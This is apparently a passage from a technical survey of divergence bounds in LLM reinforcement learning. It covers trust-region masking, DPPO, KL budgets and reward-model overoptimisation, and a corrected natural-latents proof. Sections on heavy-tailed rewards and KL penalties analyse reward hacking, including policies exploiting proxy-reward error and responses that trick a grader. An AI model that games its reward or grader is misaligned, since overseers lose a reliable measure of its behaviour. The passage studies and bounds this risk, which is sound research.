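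1. Take hybrids that draw their first t tokens from π and the rest from μ. The expected scores of neighbouring hybrids differ by the average of g_t over contexts written by π. These differences add up to J(π) − J(μ).
2. The term of L for position t is the average of g_t over contexts written by μ.
3. The error is therefore the sum over positions of the difference between these two averages.

Each difference is at most 2 × (the largest |g_t|) × (the TV between the two context distributions). The largest |g_t| is the shift in advantage caused by the policies' disagreement about the next token. The TV is the shift in contexts caused by their disagreements about all the earlier tokens.

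Let ε be the largest TV distance between the two next-token distributions in any context. The paper uses |g_t| ≤ 2ε. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, |g_t| ≤ ε also holds, so all of the paper's bounds could be halved. The figures below keep the published constants.

### From T² to T

Let δ be the largest KL(μ||π) between next-token distributions in any context. Pinsker's inequality gives ε ≤ √(δ/2), which bounds the first factor. The bounds differ mainly in where they convert KL to TV for the second factor.

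The classical bound converts KL divergence to total variation (TV) at every token and adds the TVs, so the context distributions at position t differ by at most (t − 1)ε in TV, where ε bounds the TV at each token. Summing over positions gives an error of at most 2T(T − 1)ε². If δ bounds the KL divergence at each token, Pinsker's inequality lets us take 2ε² ≤ δ, so the error is at most T(T − 1)δ.

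The Pinsker-Marginal bound adds the KL divergences first, then applies Pinsker's inequality once to convert the total to total variation (TV) distance. The TV distance between the context distributions at position t is therefore at most √((t − 1)δ/2), and the sum over positions is at most (4/3)T^(3/2)δ.

The Mixed bound uses D_seq, the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses. The context distribution at any position cannot diverge more than the whole-response distribution, so √(D_seq/2) limits the shift at every position, and the error is at most 2T√(δ·D_seq). This bound is tighter than the Pinsker-Marginal bound when D_seq is below (4/9)Tδ, which happens if most tokens diverge much less than the worst one.

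The Adaptive bound starts from a second exact decomposition, which pairs each token with the tokens after it instead of those before it. It replaces the worst-case TV at position t with the average TV there, D̄_t, and gives

4 Σ D̄_t · min(1, (T − t)ε, √((T − t)δ/2)).

The last two terms limit the shift in the remaining tokens as the classical and Pinsker-Marginal bounds do. If every position diverges as much as the worst one, this bound is no better than the Pinsker-Marginal bound.

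The table gives the paper's figures for T = 4096 and δ = 10⁻⁴. The middle column assumes that ε has been measured at 0.005 and the TV between whole responses at 0.05, both below the upper bounds from Pinsker's inequality.

| Bound | TV from Pinsker's inequality | TV measured directly | δ needed for the first figure to fall below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
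| Pinsker-Marginal | 35.0 | 24.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adaptive | at most 35.0 | at most 24.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ at worst |

The Mixed figures also assume that D_seq is 0.01 nats, about 2% of the 0.41 that δ alone would allow. The last column assumes that D_seq shrinks in proportion to δ.

These figures do not support the paper's claim that its guarantees are non-vacuous. The average score cannot change by more than 1, and with D_seq = 0.01, applying Pinsker's inequality once to whole responses lowers that limit to 0.07. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each token and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the surrogate by |L| ≤ √(T·D_seq/2) = 4.5, so L cannot exceed the 8.2 needed for the guarantee. With directly measured TV, L would have to exceed 4.1, even though the true gain is at most 0.05.

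These assumptions imply that the update cannot do much harm, but not that it helps. The bounds are better for short sequences, and at T = 100 with the same δ, even the classical bound is 0.99.

### Average KL and the worst token

All of these bounds depend on the worst context through δ or ε. The paper proves that an average cannot replace δ. Suppose μ reaches one context with probability p, the KL divergence there is 1 nat, and the policies agree everywhere else. Then D_seq = p, which can be arbitrarily small, while δ stays at 1.

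This example shows that the average can be small while the maximum is large. The error is still zero here, because both policies reach the context equally often. An earlier disagreement can make them reach it at different rates, and the error can then be nonzero. Suppose μ enters a rare branch with probability 0.001 and π enters it with probability 0.01. In the branch, μ answers correctly with probability 0.99 and π with probability 0.01. Outside the branch, both answer correctly with probability 0.5.

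The surrogate is +0.0034 because the branch looks promising in responses sampled from μ. The true change is −0.0054 because π enters the branch ten times as often and nearly always fails there. D_seq is only 0.011 nats, although the KL divergence inside the branch is 4.5. Dividing both branch probabilities by a thousand makes D_seq about a thousand times smaller, but the surrogate still has the wrong sign. The same failure occurred with the coins whose heads probabilities were 0.01 and 0.001.

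### What masking whole responses can guarantee

Trust Region Masking, the algorithm in the same paper, computes the KL divergence at every token of each sampled response. If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold δ, it drops the whole response from the gradient. The paper's objection to masking single tokens, that it leaves the two policies as far apart as before, also applies to masking whole responses.

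The error bound requires the divergence to be at most δ in every context μ can reach, including those no sample visited. The mask removes nothing when this condition holds, and the bound does not apply when it fails. In the second case, the masked surrogate can be far from the full one even if the mask rejects few responses, because the rejected responses tend to have the largest ratios. The paper acknowledges both points.

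One rejected response disproves the condition, but a batch with no rejections is only evidence for it. In the branch example with δ = 0.05, a batch of 500 responses contains no violation 61% of the time. The paper recommends keeping acceptance above 70%. That threshold can help flag problems, but meeting it doesn't show that the bound holds.

An appendix gives a guarantee that does not need the condition:

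J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L_masked − B_A − r − TV(μ,π),

where r is the probability of rejection, the TV is between whole responses, and B_A bounds the error on accepted responses. If the mask rejects 10% of responses, L_masked has to exceed 0.1 before the other terms count. The paper's way of obtaining B_A without the condition is to accept only responses in which every |log ρ_t| is at most τ. The resulting bound grows exponentially in Tτ, so for 4,096 tokens τ can't be much larger than 1/4096.

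Masking responses based on their worst token also removes longer responses more often. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens but only 66% of those with 4,096. The paper proposes variants that average over tokens to reduce this bias.

The paper's experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems. Training stayed stable with either a worst-token threshold of 0.05 nats or an average threshold of 0.001. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed to stabilize training alone but kept it stable when combined. At δ = 0.05 and T = 4096, the best bound that uses only δ is about 2,600, so the theory does not explain this stability.

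### Masking tokens by divergence

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep token-level masking but change the test. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, ignores a token when its ratio ρ_t has left a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, and the update would push it further out. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how far a distribution has moved, and compare two changes:

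| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Change in absolute probability | KL(μ‖π), this token against all others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

PPO blocks further movement in the first case and allows it in the second, although the second moves about 19 times as much probability. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) tests the divergence instead of the probability ratio. Computing the divergence over a full vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO usually computes it over just two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens combined. By the data processing inequality, this can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it.

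Most of the large experiments used a TV threshold of 0.2, which would still allow the change from 0.99 to 0.80, while the KL threshold of 0.05 would block it.

Qi and colleagues also prove two error bounds for scores between −ξ and ξ. The first, 2ξT(T − 1)ε², has the same form as the classical bound. For ξ = 1, ε = 0.2 and the longest responses in their experiments, about 16,000 tokens, it is about 21 million. The second is 4ξD̄, where D̄ is the expected sum of the token TVs over a response. It has no T² factor and doesn't depend on the worst token, but it can never certify an improvement. The average of |ρ_t − 1| under μ is twice the TV at that token, so L is at most 2ξD̄, while the guarantee requires 4ξD̄.

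The experiments support limiting divergence more strongly than the bounds do. In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO, which limits divergence, came close, but algorithms without such a limit collapsed, even at a very low learning rate.

An update involves three distributions: μ, which the generation software computes; the distribution the training software computes from the same weights; and the updated π. A third group of algorithms collapsed because they limited only the change from the second to the third, which left the difference between the first two uncontrolled. When Qi and colleagues modified DPPO only by making it limit this change instead, it collapsed too.

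They also looked for the smallest mask that would prevent collapse. Blocking updates on poorly scored responses once a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, and the blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. With a cut-off of 0.8, collapse still occurred.

In five larger runs with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A finer estimate of the divergence, using the 20 most likely tokens, did not clearly improve results. DPPO also outperformed GRPO when a learned reward model replaced the automatic checker. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended answers, DPPO's length-controlled win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training.

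### Position, smoother masks and exact correction

A uniform threshold applies the same limit at every position, but an early change affects more of the response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the weight of position t in the error bound is proportional to T − t. The paper's algorithm, CPPO, sets stricter thresholds for early tokens and also limits the average divergence over every prefix of the response. With the paper's settings for one model, this makes the T² bound eight times smaller, but it is still in the hundreds of thousands for responses of 8,000 tokens.

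The table compares the methods on three years of AIME, a mathematics competition. It gives each method's best average score during training, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, worst token | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
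| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking on the worst token, the criterion closest to the theory, performed worst of the three masking rules that preceded CPPO, by a wide margin on the largest model. The run on that model also had the longest responses, so the bias against long responses may be part of the reason. When Mao and colleagues shuffled CPPO's thresholds across positions, scores fell, which supports the claim that the order of the thresholds matters.

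*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces DPPO's on-or-off mask with a penalty that gradually weakens the gradient and reverses it beyond the threshold. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO improves PPO's test of distance but keeps its test of direction.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical bound to other divergences, using a counterpart of Pinsker's inequality for each. These inequalities replace TV² with something at least as large, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer another divergence to TV. In the paper's experiments, however, a KL-based rule averaged 41.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 39.0% for DPPO and 27.7% for GRPO.

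Weighting each token by the full product of ratios up to that point removes the error instead of bounding it. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the variance of this product. If the log ratios are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², the product after t tokens has variance e^(tσ²) − 1. A KL divergence of 10⁻⁴ nats per token corresponds to σ² = 0.0002, so the variance after 4,096 tokens is only 1.3. The exact correction may therefore be practical at this divergence, where the error bounds guarantee nothing. At 10⁻³ nats per token, the variance after 4,096 tokens is about 3,600.

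The full product made training unstable in their experiments, so their algorithm uses its t-th root. The root keeps the variance small, but under the same assumptions the weight approaches the same constant for every long response, so it hardly corrects for the shift in contexts. The algorithm still averaged 41.0% on the same four mathematics benchmarks. Its gain over DPPO may come less from this weight than from its clipping range, which narrows as the response gets longer.

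## What a KL budget says about reward and rare events

Many fine-tuning methods limit KL(π||π_ref), the divergence of the trained policy π from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The limit is meant to reduce the effect of errors in the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, the reward model, which predicts which of two responses people prefer. Its predictions become less reliable as π's responses become less like those in the reward model's training data.

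A budget KL(π||π_ref) ≤ K is a single link, so it needs no chaining until the trainer replaces the reference.

### Average reward

Suppose the reward r has mean m under π_ref and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that the average of e^(t(r−m)) under π_ref is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the average reward under π is at most

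m + √(2σ²K).

The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to g = t(r − m), which limits the gain in average reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for t > 0. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Negative values of t give the same limit on how far the average can fall.

Gaussian rewards attain the bound. With σ = 1, a budget of 0.1 nats allows a gain of 0.45, and a budget of 10 nats allows 4.5. For a reward between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and the bound becomes √(K/2), as in Pinsker's inequality. For rewards with somewhat heavier "sub-gamma" tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to K to the bound.

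*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already found this square root in experiments. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judgement and labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models. The policy was then trained to increase the proxy score. As d = √KL increased, the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly in d, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), with fitted constants α and β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

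The sub-Gaussian bound is consistent with the growth of the proxy score, but it can't predict where the gold score peaks, since it allows a fall as large as the rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the achievable gain to the amount of preference data. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian rewards, and a fraction p of them are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons, no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

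σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant one. With M = 300,000 and p = 1, the logarithm is ln(2M) ≈ 13.3, so a KL budget above 13.3 nats doesn't raise this limit. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, growth with √log M fitted the results well, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Real reward models learn about one response from similar ones, which the independence assumption rules out.

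### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers, including Gao et al., take its KL divergence from the reference to be log n − (n−1)/n.

To derive this formula, let u be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given response. If the reward has a continuous distribution, u is uniform for a single reference sample and has density nu^(n−1) for the best of n. The density ratio between the two policies depends only on u, so their KL divergence is the integral of nu^(n−1) log(nu^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n−1)/n.

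When responses are discrete, a range of values of u corresponds to the same response, so by the data processing inequality the formula is only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin with reward 1 for heads. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 = 0.693 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and grows without limit as n increases. The paper also proves that the formula is too large by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for most long responses, but it can be far too large for short answers.

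Knowing that a policy is best-of-n gives a much tighter bound on the probability of a rare harmful output than knowing only its KL divergence. The selected response can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is. If the reference produces harmful responses with probability 10⁻⁶, best-of-1,000 does so with probability at most 0.1%. A KL budget of 5.9 nats alone would allow a probability as high as 48%.

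### Heavy-tailed rewards

No KL budget limits the average reward if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

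The construction raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward, and the KL divergence is at most

(c/t) log((c/t)/Pr(r > t)).

As t grows, this goes to zero, because −log Pr(r > t) grows more slowly than t.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t ≥ 1. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With the same KL divergence, the average of a sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 1 could rise by only 0.024.

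This is the same rare-outcome problem as in the three-coin chain, where log(Q/R) had the role of the reward. KL depends on the logarithm of how much more frequent an outcome becomes, while the average reward counts the outcome's full value.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward while its KL divergence, and therefore its change in true utility, is close to zero. They prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

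Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of utility. The policy that maximises average reward minus β·KL(π||π_ref) is proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β). If the errors are independent, this reweighting splits into one factor for utility and one for the error, so optimisation still favours high utility. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice, and suggest that dependence explains the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

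Two open reward models showed no clear evidence of heavy tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences in one of them found a best score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.019. Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails, but it can introduce a new error where extreme outcomes matter, as in financial trading.

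Limiting a stronger divergence than KL also helps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. For order 2, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the change in average reward to √(χ²(π||π_ref)) times the reward's standard deviation under the reference. In the example with rewards above a million, χ² is about 10⁸, so even a very loose limit on χ² would exclude that policy.

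### A χ² penalty in preference training

A χ² penalty also limits a reward model's error under a new policy. If the model's root mean squared error under π_ref is e, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average absolute error under π is at most e√(1 + χ²(π||π_ref)). KL gives no comparable bound. Raising one response's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 1.2% produces a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats, but it can raise the average absolute error to 12e.

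*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, while the new variant, χPO, uses β(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)). For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty raises any response's probability by at most a factor of about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the factor can reach about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 11 under the combined penalty and about 22,000 under KL alone.

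An example from the χPO paper shows the effect. Half the time, the reference policy chooses a safe action with reward 1/2. It chooses a good action and a bad action with probability 1/(2n) each, and otherwise chooses a worthless fourth action. A dataset of n pairs may contain neither the good nor the bad action, so the learner can mistake the bad one for the best. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-regularised policy then chooses the bad action half the time, while χPO's policy chooses it 0.4% of the time. A larger β would make the KL-regularised policy choose the bad action less often, but would leave more probability on the worthless one.

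Let π* be any policy to compare against, and let C = 1 + χ²(π*||π_ref). For a finite policy class Π and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V bounds the differences between the rewards that policies in Π imply. Only π* has to be well covered by the reference. Comparable bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

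The guarantee holds only if Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty and people's preferences follow a standard logistic model. The factor e^(2R) also grows quickly, from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on C, which the trainer doesn't know, and a β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C. If the reference almost never produces the responses that π* often produces, C is so large that the bound is vacuous.

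### The probability of one event

Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, so for a specific harmful output it is better to use the two-outcome divergence from its proof directly. Let b be the output's probability under π_ref and a its probability under π. The budget K is then also an upper bound on

kl(a||b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

*ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that the rest of KL(π||π_ref) comes from how the policies differ among harmful responses and among all others.

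For a above b, kl(a||b) increases with a, so the largest possible a solves kl(a||b) = K. The equation has no closed-form solution, but binary search solves it quickly. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* recommends the same method for finding b when a is known.

With b = 10⁻⁶ and K = 0.1, trying a = 0.0119 gives 0.1117 − 0.0118 = 0.0999, just under K, so the harmful output has a probability of at most about 1.2%. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 22%. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the probability of harmful responses.

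The bound of 1.2% is the best possible, because a policy can attain it by changing only how often it produces harmful responses. The bound falls slowly as harmful responses become rarer, and is still 0.7% when b = 10⁻⁹.

The bound's insensitivity to b helps when b is uncertain. If none of a million sampled responses is harmful, b is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, and using that figure raises the bound only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

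The new policy has to come first in the divergence. If the known bound is instead KL(π_ref||π) ≤ 0.1, the harmful output's probability can rise from 10⁻⁶ to 9.5%, and this limit stays near 1 − e^(−0.1) however rare the output is under the reference. RLHF penalties normally use KL(π||π_ref), which has the new policy first, but the trust-region thresholds in the previous section put the old policy first.

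The budget must also cover whole responses, because a limit of 0.1 nats per token would allow 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the budget is an average over prompts, a and b are averages over the same prompts, and the harmful output can be much more likely than average on a particular prompt.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the bound is useful only if both b and K are small, but useful training often needs a larger K. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same two-outcome formula to find the minimum KL a given improvement requires. Raising the rate of correct answers on a problem from 0.1% to 50% takes at least 2.8 nats. A budget of that size would also allow the probability of the harmful output to rise from one in a million to 24%.

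A KL penalty doesn't favour correct responses over harmful ones with the same reward, either. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that at the optimum of the penalised objective, equally rewarded responses keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1% of the time and tricks the grader 0.1% of the time. If both earn full reward and all other responses earn none, the probability of tricking the grader approaches 9.1% as the penalty weakens.

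### Replacing the reference after each round

Trainers differ on whether to keep a fixed reference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs with no explicit KL penalty, and argues that a penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the objective and updates shrink.

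Each reset of the reference policy adds a link to the chain. If every round reaches its penalised optimum, π_i is proportional to π_(i−1)·e^(r/β), so after n rounds π_n is proportional to π_0·e^(nr/β). As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes, this is the same as training once against the original reference with penalty β/n. In its experiments, however, resets did better than gradually weakening the penalty on a fixed reference.

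For a Gaussian reward, each round shifts the mean by the same amount, so n rounds of ε nats each end at a divergence of n²ε nats from the starting distribution. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats reach 10 nats, and the average reward can rise by 4.5 standard deviations. If the reference stays fixed, a budget of 0.1 nats limits the rise to 0.45 standard deviations, however long training lasts.

The probability of a rare event can grow faster. The event bound chains directly, because the largest possible probability a after one round becomes the reference probability b for the next. The table starts from a probability of 10⁻⁶ and allows 0.1 nats per round. The last column shows the bound when KL is measured from the original reference, with a budget equal to the sum of the rounds' budgets.

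| Rounds | Reset each round, two-outcome bound | Reset each round, Pinsker | Fixed reference, total budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 45% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 24% | 67% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 66% | vacuous | 5.1% |

A reward that favours only the harmful output would produce the two-outcome figures. After two rounds, the divergence from the original reference would be 0.90 nats, more than twice the n²ε = 0.4 of the Gaussian case.

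Resets can help a policy keep its coverage, the probability it places on the best responses, but these bounds don't measure that benefit. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a fixed KL penalty weak enough to allow much improvement doesn't prevent coverage from collapsing. With resets, the policy can keep its coverage and still approach the optimum if training solves each round accurately enough. However, keeping coverage doesn't limit how much probability a harmful response gains if the reward favours it.

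Restarting the policy itself from the original supervised model each round avoids the chain, because every new policy is then one link from that model, however many rounds came before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways of alternating between collecting preferences and training. Restarting this way, with the preference data from all rounds pooled, led to less overoptimisation than continuing from the last policy.

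A trainer who does reset the reference can still estimate KL(π_n||π_0) directly by sampling responses from π_n and averaging log(π_n/π_0) over them. If that divergence is 0.5 nats after five rounds, the harmful output's probability is at most 5.1%, whereas chaining gives a bound of 66%. The estimate can be too low, though, if the sample misses rare responses with very large ratios.

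## A failed proof and its repair: resampling natural latents

In August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell published an argument that tried to work around KL's lack of a triangle inequality by converting three links to Hellinger distance, adding them, and converting the sum back to KL. About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the conversion back to KL was invalid and the theorem false, although the chain does hold in Hellinger distance.

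### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but that nobody observes directly. Let P be the joint distribution of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, and write X for the pair of observables. Λ is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ (mediation) and either observable alone is enough to recover Λ (redundancy). *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a biased die rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the first batch of rolls gives no information about the second, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias closely.

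Wentworth and Lorell want such variables for translating concepts between agents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latents, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's. Hers can be computed from either observable, so it contains only information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Bob's latent must contain all of that information. Only natural latents give Alice this guarantee for every latent Bob might use, because he could use X₁ or X₂ itself, and hers would have to be a function of either one.

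In practice the conditions hold only approximately. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two copies of a fair bit, one of which noise replaces with an independent bit 1% of the time. The copies still share 0.66 of the original 0.69 nats, but no variable other than a constant can be computed with certainty from both. The theory therefore needs error terms, and Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergences from P to the nearest distributions that satisfy each condition exactly:

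- KL(P||Q), where Q = P[X] P[Λ|X₁], is the redundancy error for X₁.
- KL(P||S), where S = P[X] P[Λ|X₂], is the redundancy error for X₂.
- KL(P||M), where M = P[Λ] P[X₁|Λ] P[X₂|Λ], is the mediation error.

We call a latent with small errors of this kind a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter redundancy condition, in which the entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) replace the two redundancy errors. These entropies measure how uncertain we remain about Λ once we know one observable. If we attach an unrelated fair coin toss to a latent, its stochastic errors do not change, but both entropies rise by 0.69 nats because we cannot predict the toss from either observable.

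Translation requires deterministic natural latents. If Λ is Alice's latent, then by the chain rule its entropy given Bob's latent is at most H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂) plus the mediation error of Bob's latent. But stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data. In *$500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell asked whether a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one that is almost as good. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). The first step of the proof was to resample the latent.

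### The resampling argument

To resample Λ from X₁, we discard its value and draw a new one from P[Λ|X₁]. The new joint distribution is Q, so the redundancy error for X₁ is now zero. The redundancy error for X₂ is KL(Q||R), where R = P[X] Q[Λ|X₂]. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that if KL(P||Q) and KL(P||S) are both at most ε, then KL(Q||R) is at most 9ε. (They resampled from X₂, so their version has the two observables swapped.)

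The argument had three steps:

1. **Scale the errors down.** Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a fixed blank value. The blank is equally likely whatever the observables are, so it adds nothing to any error, and every error is multiplied by p. Any counterexample could therefore be scaled down to one with arbitrarily small errors, and it is enough to prove the bound for small errors.
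2. **Replace KL with squared Hellinger distance.** As the errors go to zero, treat each KL divergence as 2H².
3. **Use the triangle inequality.** Go from Q to P, from P to S, and from S to R. The distance from P to Q and the distance from P to S are each at most √(ε/2). R and S come from Q and P by averaging over X₁ given X₂, and squared Hellinger distance is convex, so the distance from S to R is at most the distance from P to Q. The whole route is at most 3√(ε/2) long, which gives 2H²(Q,R) ≤ 9ε.

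Jeremy Gillen commented under the post that the scaling step felt "like magic". That step turned out to be correct, but it cannot be combined with the second step.

### The flaw

The second step, like the Fisher approximation, is accurate only when the density ratio P/Q is close to 1, which small errors alone do not guarantee. Scaling never brings the ratio closer to 1, because it multiplies both P and Q by p at every value of Λ except the blank.

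In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen and Harwood illustrate this with an outcome whose probability is zp under P and zq under Q. As z goes to zero, so does √P − √Q. But the third-order term in the expansion contains the cube of (√q − √p)/√p, in which z has cancelled.

Lorell first replied that the expansion multiplies this term by P, so it still goes to zero. It does, but the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the relative error stays the same. If an outcome has probability z under P and z/1000 under Q, KL divided by 2H² tends to 3.15 rather than 1 as z shrinks. After checking the counterexample code, Lorell agreed that the approximation needs a ratio near 1 and that the scaling does not provide it.

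Wentworth and Lorell had justified the expansion by noting that KL is smooth for strictly positive distributions. Smoothness is enough when Q approaches a fixed P, but in their argument P changes too, and the region around P where the expansion is accurate shrinks as fast as the errors do.

The Hellinger part of the argument works for errors of any size, without scaling or an expansion. Since H² ≤ KL, each of the three distances is at most √ε, so H²(Q,R) ≤ 9ε. This does not imply that KL(Q||R) ≤ 9ε.

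### A counterexample with two bits

A small example shows how the theorem fails. Let X₁ be 1 with probability 2m. When X₁ = 1, X₂ is a fair coin toss, and when X₁ = 0, X₂ is 0. The latent Λ is a copy of X₂.

The redundancy error for X₂ and the mediation error are both zero. The redundancy error for X₁ is 2m log 2 ≈ 1.39m, because X₁ leaves the coin toss undetermined. Resampling from X₁ replaces Λ with a second, independent toss whenever X₁ = 1. For small m, the probabilities are approximately as follows.

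| X₁, X₂, Λ | P, original | Q, resampled | R, Q refactored through X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 − 2m | 1 − 2m | 1 − 2.5m |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | m/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | m | m/2 | m |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | m/2 | m²/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | m/2 | m/2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | m | m/2 | m/2 |

The trouble comes from the outcome 1, 0, 1. It never occurs under P, so it adds nothing to the original errors. Under Q it has probability m/2, which is 1/m times its probability under R, so it adds about (m/2) log(1/m) to KL(Q||R). The new redundancy error as a multiple of the old one is about

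0.36 log(1/m) + 0.11,

which has no upper limit as m goes to zero. It is 1.8 for m = 0.01, 5.1 for m = 10⁻⁶ and 10.1 for m = 10⁻¹².

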